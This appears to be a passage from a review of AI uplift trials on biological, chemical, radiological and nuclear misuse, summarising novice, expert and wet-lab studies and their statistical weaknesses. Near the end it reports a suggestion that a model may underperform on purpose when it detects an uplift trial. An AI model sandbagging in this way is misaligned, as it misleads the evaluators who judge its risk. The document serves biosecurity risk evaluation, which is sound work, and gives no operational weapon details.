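*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. When working with AI models, they could consult several at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and check one against another. When working without them, they could search the internet but could not use any AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

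The main result was that novices with the models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues label that interval as one for an odds ratio, and their adjusted accuracy figures fit this reading. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so the odds of a correct answer rose about fourfold, while accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold. That is still a large uplift, but smaller than "4.16× more accurate" implies.

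The results on the written and multiple-choice tests also come from only ten people, however many questions they answered. These ten had no science background and did the tests over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical training and could program, and they typically did one coding task each. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they were not necessarily novices with AI.

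On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score was 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them. On a related test about human pathogens, the averages were 10.4% and 41.3%. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

A long virology design task was the exception. Participants averaged 58.2% without the models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because they had given all participants the published paper behind the task. Nobody had to find the right source, and finding sources may be much of what a model contributes on other tasks. Some refusals by the models and a section accidentally left out of the instructions also weaken the comparison, but it still suggests that a trial's result can depend on what the researchers give the control group.

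Novices with the models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, including a virology test on which the experts scored 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the result does not mean that a novice with a model would beat an expert with one. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

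The best model working alone scored 49.2% on that molecular biology test, nearly double the score of the novices who could consult models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices with models scored 42.2%. On the pathogen test, the novices with models scored 41.3%, almost the same as the models' average. They clearly did better than the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended tasks. However, a few participants had found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted online, so the result on that test is weak evidence for this idea.

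The novices often lost points by using the models badly. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better, since the models were usually better at the task than they were. Novices were also overconfident, scoring about 45% with the models and about 35% without them when they were completely confident in their answers. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore understate what a model would add for someone who knew when to rely on it.

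Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with the models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce harmful use in realistic situations. This conclusion goes too far because the participants were answering test questions and had no harmful aim. The figure is also weaker evidence than a count of harmful requests that the models answered, because it only counts people who did not mention difficulty.

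### Amazon's results in four domains

Anthropic's planning trial and the novice study both concerned biology. Amazon's trial applied one set of rules to four domains and measured two kinds of uplift. The rules, which Gupta and colleagues call threshold exceedance criteria, specify who may take part, what kind of attack the plans must cover and how much improvement counts.

The participants worked in three groups, with about 45 people per group in most domains:

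- The control-only group planned without the model for one day.
- The treatment-only group planned with the model for one day.
- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then spent four hours on a second day revising those plans with it.

Gupta and colleagues define generative uplift, the effect on creating a plan, as the difference between the treatment-only group's plans and all the plans that people wrote without the model on the first day. They define revisionist uplift, the effect on revising a plan, as the difference between the crossover group's plans before and after revision.

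The comparison for creating plans is sounder than the one for revising them. The crossover group had four extra hours as well as the model, so any improvement in its plans may have come from the extra time. A fourth group, revising its plans with internet search alone, would have separated the two effects.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift on a measure as "material" only if the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the measure's range, for example 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. Under the written rule, both conditions had to hold for both creating and revising plans.

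Requiring a minimum difference between groups prevents trivial differences in a large trial from being treated as a cause for concern. But it can exclude important changes when success is rare, since a rise in the estimated chance of success from 2% to 8% would fall below the minimum.

The correction also makes the rule strict, because in a domain with 25 comparisons, each must be significant at the 0.2% level. The chemical part of the trial compared 45 plans created with the model with 92 created without it. At that threshold, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. A finding of no material uplift therefore does not rule out moderate effects.

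Only the radiological domain showed material uplift:

| Domain | Model-assisted plans with expert-level ratings | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical threshold for delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

Even the radiological result is not entirely clear. Gupta and colleagues mark it as passing, but their rule required gains in both creating and revising plans, and the significant gains they describe are in creating them. In the chemical domain, revision improved some practical aspects of the plans but not the science. In at least one domain, results for creating and revising plans changed significantly in opposite directions.

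#### Why expert-level ratings did not mean uplift

In each of the four domains, the experts rated some model-assisted plans as expert-level. A plan earned that rating if its scientific instruction matched what an experienced teacher with a doctorate would give, and a domain passed if at least 10% of its plans earned it. All four domains passed easily, but only one showed material uplift.

The difference arises because the experts gave these ratings only to plans written with the model, so nobody knows how many of the control group's internet-only plans would have earned them. Good instructions may also have been available through a search engine. Because the criterion needed only one plan in ten, a domain could pass while the average plan hardly improved. The rating is a poor measure of uplift, since 69% of chemical plans and 68% of radiological plans reached expert level, but only the radiological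 domain passed the test for uplift.

The estimated chances of delivery have a similar limitation. The experts estimated how likely each model-assisted plan was to release the harmful agent or, in the nuclear case, deliver the material. The table gives the lower of the technical and practical experts' averages. Gupta and colleagues compared these estimates with the record of past plots or thefts, so the thresholds differ greatly between domains. The radiological threshold of 7% comes from three cases out of 42. The chemical plans' 11% would have exceeded it, and the radiological plans' 23% would have fallen below the chemical and biological thresholds. A domain can therefore exceed its threshold because past attackers rarely succeeded, regardless of what the model contributed.

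After the radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. In a retest with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The original figures therefore describe the model before these changes, not the released version.

### Trials in the newest system cards

By 2026, Anthropic was also testing biologists with doctorates, because trials with novices could not show whether a model helps people who already have training. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave such biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. They had no background in biological weapons or defence. The scoring guide had 96 points and 18 critical checks, and a protocol that failed any one of the checks would not have worked.

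Six people in the control group used only the internet, ten people used Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve used Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone five times. People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6 and 4.0 for Mythos Preview alone. No participant wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures. The control group scored 27% of the points on average and the model alone scored 68%, according to notes on the trial in *Section 2*.

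An average number of errors can hide how fast people are approaching a workable protocol. Suppose a protocol has the same chance of passing each of the 18 checks, and the checks are independent. An average of 6.6 failures then implies about a 0.03% chance of passing them all, and an average of 4.3 implies about 0.7%. Failures fall by about a third, but the chance of a flawless protocol rises about 27-fold. At 1.8 failures, the level below which Anthropic would have called the result notable, the chance would be 15%. These figures illustrate why a model can seem to improve slowly until people using it start to succeed. They are not estimates for Mythos Preview, because real errors are unlikely to be independent.

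Anthropic also applies the name "uplift trial" to exercises with no control group. In one for the same system card, ten biologists with doctorates all used Mythos Preview to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. This result is useful evidence about the quality of the plans, but it doesn't measure uplift.

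In September 2026, Anthropic compared specialists with generalists in the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1, and again everyone had the model. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The evidence for that conclusion would be stronger if the exercise had also measured the gap between specialists and generalists without the model. A modest gap would also be hard to detect with only five teams.

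The next exercise, for Mythos 5.2, had one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that people worked more than seven times as fast with the model.

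That would be a very large saving, but it depends on the graders' guess about how long people would take without AI. The graders also gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so much of the time was saved on plans that probably would not have worked. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its next biological threshold, but asked what result would have shown that it had. He also doubted that this method would give warning before a model crossed the threshold. A control group would replace the estimate of 15 days with a measurement, though it would not settle where the threshold should be.

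Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on other tests to show that a new model resembles an older one.

### From a graded plan to a real attempt

Nobody in these trials carried out a plan, so no one can check the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success. Gupta and colleagues call this the most fundamental limitation of their study. Their graders also judged each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. This helps show which stages a model improves, but a high score for a late stage means little if the plan would have failed at an earlier one.

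The scores also leave out much of what a real attacker would need. Anthropic lists access to materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words. Its virology protocol trial has the same gap, and Anthropic warns that even experts would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out. Higher scores for written plans can therefore overstate how much a model helps an attacker.

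Scoring written plans can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. A participant who hands in a plan with a critical error fails, but a person doing the work might notice the error, ask the model what went wrong and try again. Time limits can bias the result in either direction. Given several months, people with only the internet might catch up with those who had a model, or people with the model might correct the errors that ruined their plans. Trials that last a few hours or days can't show which would happen.

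Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to connect test results to expected harm by estimating the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold. Some of the missing evidence is about whether people can carry out the steps they have written down, and getting it requires laboratory trials.

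## Controlled trials in a working laboratory

Few researchers have had people try the laboratory work itself, with and without a model. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people. If it divided them evenly, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all four people in one group succeeded and nobody in the other did, so a pilot this small is mainly useful for trying out the method.

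Active Site, a non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant effect of AI on the trial's main outcome. The result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

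### Eight weeks at the bench

The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological fields and about a third from other scientific or technical fields, so they were novices in the laboratory but not always in biology. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI.

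The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and could consult several at once. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that developers add to detect and block dangerous content. The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, but the team blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could ask another person for help. Four people in the internet group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

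Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials and a harmless virus:

- micropipetting, which means measuring very small volumes of liquid;
- cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing;
- molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA;
- virus production;
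- RNA quantification, which means measuring how much RNA a sample contains.

The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, and the main outcome was success at all three. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol. They had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

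Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the scientists who assessed them did not know who had used AI. The team registered the trial before participants started work, and registered its statistical analysis plan before learning who was in which group. After the trial, it lowered the success threshold for virus production to allow for the small amounts of material that participants had received. It made this change before seeing the results by group, which reduces the concern that it chose the threshold to get a particular result.

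Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept them in their groups and counted them as not completing the tasks, which prevents bias if less able people were more likely to leave one group than the other. Attendance was balanced, with 64 people in each group attending at least 35 sessions.

### Results for the five tasks

Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The table gives these results alongside the success rates the team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. In each pair of percentages, the internet group comes first.

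| Task | Assumed success, internet and AI | Actual success, internet and AI | Actual risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | – | 78%, 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53%, 58% | 55.3%, 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | – | 7%, 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
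| All three core tasks | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

No difference in the table is statistically significant. The clearest sign of uplift is in cell culture, where the p-value was 0.059. The team used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also checks whether AI made people perform worse, would give a p-value of about 0.1. Among the 128 people with good attendance, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which is significant on the one-sided test (p = 0.025). The team did not correct for testing several tasks, so this result is suggestive at best.

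The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, in a calculation that includes participants who never succeeded. The AI group made a median of three attempts, compared with four in the internet group.

The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group at molecular cloning. The team had expected AI to help most with this task, raising the success rate by 27 percentage points. Cloning and virus production were also much harder for both groups than the team had assumed, but its assumption about the internet group's success at cell culture was almost exactly right.

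### Partial progress

The table counts participants who did nearly everything right as failures, along with those who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four tasks after micropipetting into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step except the last step of cloning, so the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 steps. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plainer summary of the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17.

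Both counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead at every step. Hong and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical analysis of the furthest step each person reached. It gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. That is reasonable evidence of some benefit, but it doesn't show how much the benefit matters. Ten people in each group reached the halfway mark that the team had set in advance for virus production.

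Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks into one estimate. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so that each task provides some information about the others, and they allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If their assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

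This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the team chose the analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded. It is also for one task, and small gains can compound over a project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. For the three core tasks in this trial, the same analysis gave a lower ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

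### Why AI could still have doubled success

The team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The trial was large enough for those rates, since about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so even a large proportional effect would have changed the result for very few people.

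The internet group had five successes, so doubling the success rate would mean about ten in the AI group. The AI group needed 13, or about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for a significant result on the team's test. If AI had doubled the success rate and the AI group had the expected ten or so successes, the team would still have reported no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would have a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would be 73%.

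The trial gives much stronger evidence against a large increase in percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points. Doubling the internet group's rate would add 6.6 points, which is just inside the interval, but the 21.6-point increase the team had assumed is far outside it. The result suggests that the AI of mid-2025 did not enable many more novices to complete these tasks within eight weeks, but it does not show that AI added nothing.

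### What experts had predicted

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. That predicted 15-point gap is also well outside the trial's interval.

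Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their techniques are for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

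A small change seems right, since the trial had ruled out a very large effect on novices but not a moderate one. The forecasters also did not expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which the AI group succeeded five times as often as the internet group (25% against 5%), their median estimate of the outbreak's probability rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A less than proportional rise is plausible because much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who already have laboratory skills.

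### How people used the models

Low use of AI does not explain the result. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time using the models than any single website. But 40% of them never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find what went wrong.

Participants who used the models more did not do clearly better at cell culture. The odds of success rose by an estimated 39% for each standard deviation of extra use, but the interval runs from a 29% fall to a 173% rise. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, since people may ask for more help when they are struggling.

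Between the second week and the eighth, members of the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group, which could not use the models, became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's loss of confidence to the models' limitations rather than to general discouragement.

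Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, better than text does. The comparison is slightly biased against AI, because participants could split their answers among models from three companies, while YouTube was a single option.

One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation organization METR (2026), lists reasons the trial might understate what AI can do. Many people are slow to learn to use new models, and it can take months for other companies to build useful tools on top of them. The author also notes that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice attempting laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach.

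Other features of the trial may have made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, they tackled the tasks separately, and the team had simplified some of the tasks, particularly cloning. But participants had only 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home. These features affect both groups' success rates, and it is unclear whether they widen or narrow the difference between the groups.

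### Wrong advice from the models

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the cloning task, which had shown the largest gap between expected and actual uplift. They read the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out whether people had failed in their practical work or had started with the wrong plan.

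Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and the right method for joining them. They could do this at a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues expected models to be especially useful for it. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials and 56 of them asked for the correct ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. Most failures therefore seemed to come after the planning, during the practical work.

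However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that they often then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues classified people again by what they had used in their last attempt:

| What happened to the 77 people in the AI group | Original analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong pieces of DNA | 4 | 27 |
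| Right pieces, wrong method | not counted | 4 |
| Right preparation, but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people reached the practical step with the right pieces and method. If only they are counted, the success rate at that step rises from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29), and the number of failures that could be due to poor practical skill alone falls from 44 to 17.

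The 41% is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who used the wrong pieces might also have made practical mistakes with the right ones. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able than the rest. The new analysis changes the explanation for why 65 of the 77 people in the AI group failed at cloning, but it does not change the trial's result that the other 12 succeeded.

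The conversations showed that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and that the AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. The new analysis shows how much difference such errors could have made. It also attributes some of the bad answers to poorly written prompts, which the models handled badly. A biologist who asked a precise question might have got a better answer from the same model.

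The explanation matters because developers can correct a model's mistakes much faster than people can acquire practical skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important errors the 2025 models made. As a rough illustration, suppose all 60 people who asked for materials had received correct advice and followed it, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12, raising the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%.

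If the number of people completing all three core tasks also doubled, it would rise from four to about eight. In a trial of the same size, that would still be too few for a statistically significant difference unless the internet group did worse than before. A repeat with better models could therefore produce another null result even if correct advice had doubled the number of successes.

### Is tacit knowledge the real barrier?

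Biologists have long seen tacit knowledge, skill and judgement that people usually learn through experience, as an obstacle to novices who want to make a weapon. Some commentators took the Active Site result as support for this view. If the main obstacle is a lack of practical skill, a model that answers questions more accurately will not remove it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this view treats very different skills as one. Simple manual techniques, such as pipetting, take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably, or to recognize a common failure, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions, or to work out why an experiment has failed in a way that nobody has documented, can take years. They accept that this last kind of judgement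 is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic skills.

They also point to the many people who have acquired those skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but it is weaker evidence about someone working alone, because most of these people had teachers and colleagues.

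The trial provides better evidence on that point, because its participants had no teacher. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, skills that beginners traditionally learn from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. The virus production results provide weaker support, since only 12% of the internet group and 18% of the AI group succeeded. But participants could not start that task until they had made progress with their cells, so some may have failed because they ran out of time.

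The cell culture result also helps separate the absolute risk from the risk AI adds, which the debate often combines. If novices can learn practical skills from online videos, those skills are not much of a barrier, and the absolute risk is higher than people have assumed. But the videos are available without AI. The easier it is to learn from them, the less AI can add to the risk by teaching practical skills, and the more its contribution depends on help with planning and troubleshooting.

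Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already argued from a series of examples, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that existing models could give motivated users enough guidance to develop biological weapons. Examples can show that good guidance is available, but not how often a person would succeed by following it. In the trial, few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI. The two findings are compatible if a small number of determined people can complete tasks that most novices cannot.

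### What newer models might change

Models have improved most clearly at the kind of planning that went wrong in the cloning task. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median human expert on all three of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on every run of a task that involved designing pieces of DNA. Two other models had perfect scores on a task that involved instructing a laboratory robot. SecureBio tested the models alone, without novices.

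AI still seems much weaker at deciding what to do next in a real research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them to choose the next step. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions in the novice study.) The two best agents, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. Those criteria came from the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent would lose marks for a different but equally good choice. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it.

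This is close to the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues consider a real barrier, but participants in the Active Site trial needed little of it. Their tasks were standard, with known solutions. For a novice doing similar work, correct advice about materials and methods probably matters more than skill in planning new research.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what would happen if Active Site repeated its trial. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts predate the new analysis of the cloning task. That analysis gives a reason to expect more than 7%, because the 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that may have held the AI group back. Active Site has said it intends to repeat and refine the trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more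 advanced models as future work.

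## What can go wrong in an uplift trial

Uplift trials are harder to control than drug trials. Developers may update a chatbot while a study is running, so participants may not all use the same version. People in the control group can open a chatbot on their phones. Participants also know whether they are using one, while a drug trial can use a placebo to hide who is taking the drug.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. (RCTs are randomized controlled trials.) The interviews, led by researchers at RAND, covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants and a range from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Six studies were about biology, and seven tried to assess worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so developers' own trials may have problems that the interviews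 missed.

Paskov and colleagues sort the problems by three kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a study's task, comparison and measurements represent what the researchers want to study. Scores for written plans, for example, are a weak measure of the ability to carry out an attack. Internal validity is whether the model caused the difference between the groups. External validity is whether the same effect would appear with other people, in other settings or at other times. A well-randomized study of students answering quiz questions could have excellent internal validity but still be a poor guide to what attackers would do.

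### Testing only some routes to harm

Researchers can study only a few of the ways someone might do harm, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Suppose, using invented figures, that people succeed 10% of the time by route A and 2% of the time by route B, and that a model doesn't change the success rate for route A but raises the rate for route B to 15%. A trial of route A would show no uplift, and a trial of route B would show that the model multiplies success by 7.5. If people could choose the better route, their success rate would rise from 10% to 15%, so a trial that fixes the route can underestimate or overestimate the uplift.

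In Amazon's planning trial, Gupta and colleagues gave everyone in a domain the same type of weapon and the same target, which made the plans easier to compare. But the trial could not measure whether the model would have helped people choose a weapon or target, so it understates the uplift if the model is good at that.

Interviewees suggested asking specialists, before a trial starts, how well its task represents the real one and what each possible result would mean. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more formal check, in which researchers describe tasks on a shared set of dimensions and measure how similar the tasks are. They would rely on a safe task only if performance on it predicted performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation. That could still leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check the predictions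 against a real attack.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

If a model helps people, a trial will underestimate how much when members of the control group secretly use it or learn from participants who have it. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% with it, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate is then 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%, or 15%, so the trial would measure an increase of 15 percentage points instead of 20, and a ratio of 2 instead of 3.

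One interviewee expected cheating to be much more common in uplift trials than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Hong and colleagues took strong precautions in the Active Site laboratory trial. They issued laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and kept the two groups in separate spaces. Zhang and colleagues recorded all use of the models on their own platform, but could not rule out that people used AI elsewhere. The ten participants who took turns working with and without the models could also carry what they had learned from a model into their work without one.

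Most of those ten were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat. But they also had less reason to persist than an attacker would. Paying people for success would make their motivation more realistic, but it would also give them more reason to cheat.

Interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. But excluding data can introduce a new bias. If the people who cheated were the ones struggling most, removing them makes the control group look more able than it was. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, then separately estimating the effect on people who followed the rules. In the example above, a researcher who knew that a quarter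 of the control group had cheated could divide the 15-point difference by 0.75 and recover the true 20 points. This correction works only if group assignment affects results solely through use of the model.

### Models that change during the study

Developers can change a model, its filters or its hidden instructions without telling researchers. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, although its name had not changed, and could no longer get the earlier version. The measured uplift falls if a model refuses more requests and rises if the model improves.

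The damage also depends on who gets the change. If everyone in the AI group gets it on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result reflects a mixture of versions. If some participants finish before the change and others start after it, researchers may mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people.

METR counts four frontier models released during the Active Site trial. Participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so neither had much time to affect the result. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

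The usual way to stop a model from changing during a trial is for the developer to keep one version fixed and available until the trial ends. This needs the developer's cooperation. A study of one model before its release should use a fixed version, but a study of what people can achieve with commercial AI over a summer should let participants use new models as they appear, as Active Site did, because the public would have them too.

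### Skill and expectations

An interviewee at an AI company said that someone completely new to AI might gain little from a model at first but succeed with it six months later. Beginners' results therefore tend to understate the uplift for experienced users, but results tend to overstate attackers' uplift if the participants have more experience with AI than the attackers they represent.

If chance puts more of the skilled users in one group, the comparison is unfair. Researchers can prevent this by measuring people's skill beforehand and randomizing separately within each skill level. Training everyone before randomization, as Hong and colleagues did, reduces differences in skill but cannot replace months of practice. Testing whether skilled users gain more than unskilled ones is much harder. The guidelines estimate that it takes about four times as many participants as testing for the average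 effect.

Participants know which group they are in, so their expectations can also bias the result. People given a famous chatbot may try harder, or may relax and accept its first answer, while people without one may give up early or work harder to compensate. The direction of this bias is unknown in general.

Researchers can hide from graders which group each participant was in, record how long people work, and give both groups a similar screen layout, but participants without a chatbot will still know they don't have one. A trial comparing two models could hide which one each person has, but it would then measure the gain over an older model rather than over the internet. Paskov and colleagues point out that the effect of participants' expectations is not always an error to remove. People outside a trial also know they are using AI, so researchers may want to include the effect of their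 confidence when predicting real behaviour, but not when measuring how good the model's advice is.

Anterola and colleagues note that a model may also underperform if it detects that it is in an uplift trial, and that this could explain an apparent dip in results for Claude Opus 4.6. If so, the trial understates what the model can contribute, and better training for the participants would not fix this.

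### Stand-ins for attackers

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students, professionals or specialists. Gupta and colleagues tried to make participants think more like attackers by giving each of them about a page on an invented attacker's life and motives. In three domains the attacker acted alone with $7,500, and in the nuclear domain the attacker was a smuggler with $75,000. A budget makes plans more realistic, but participants cannot acquire years of commitment by reading about someone's grievances for a few minutes.

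Volunteers probably persist less than a determined attacker, which lowers success rates in both groups. The effect on uplift is less clear. A determined attacker might gain more from the model than a volunteer would, by questioning it until its advice worked, or might gain less, because they would eventually have found the answer without AI.

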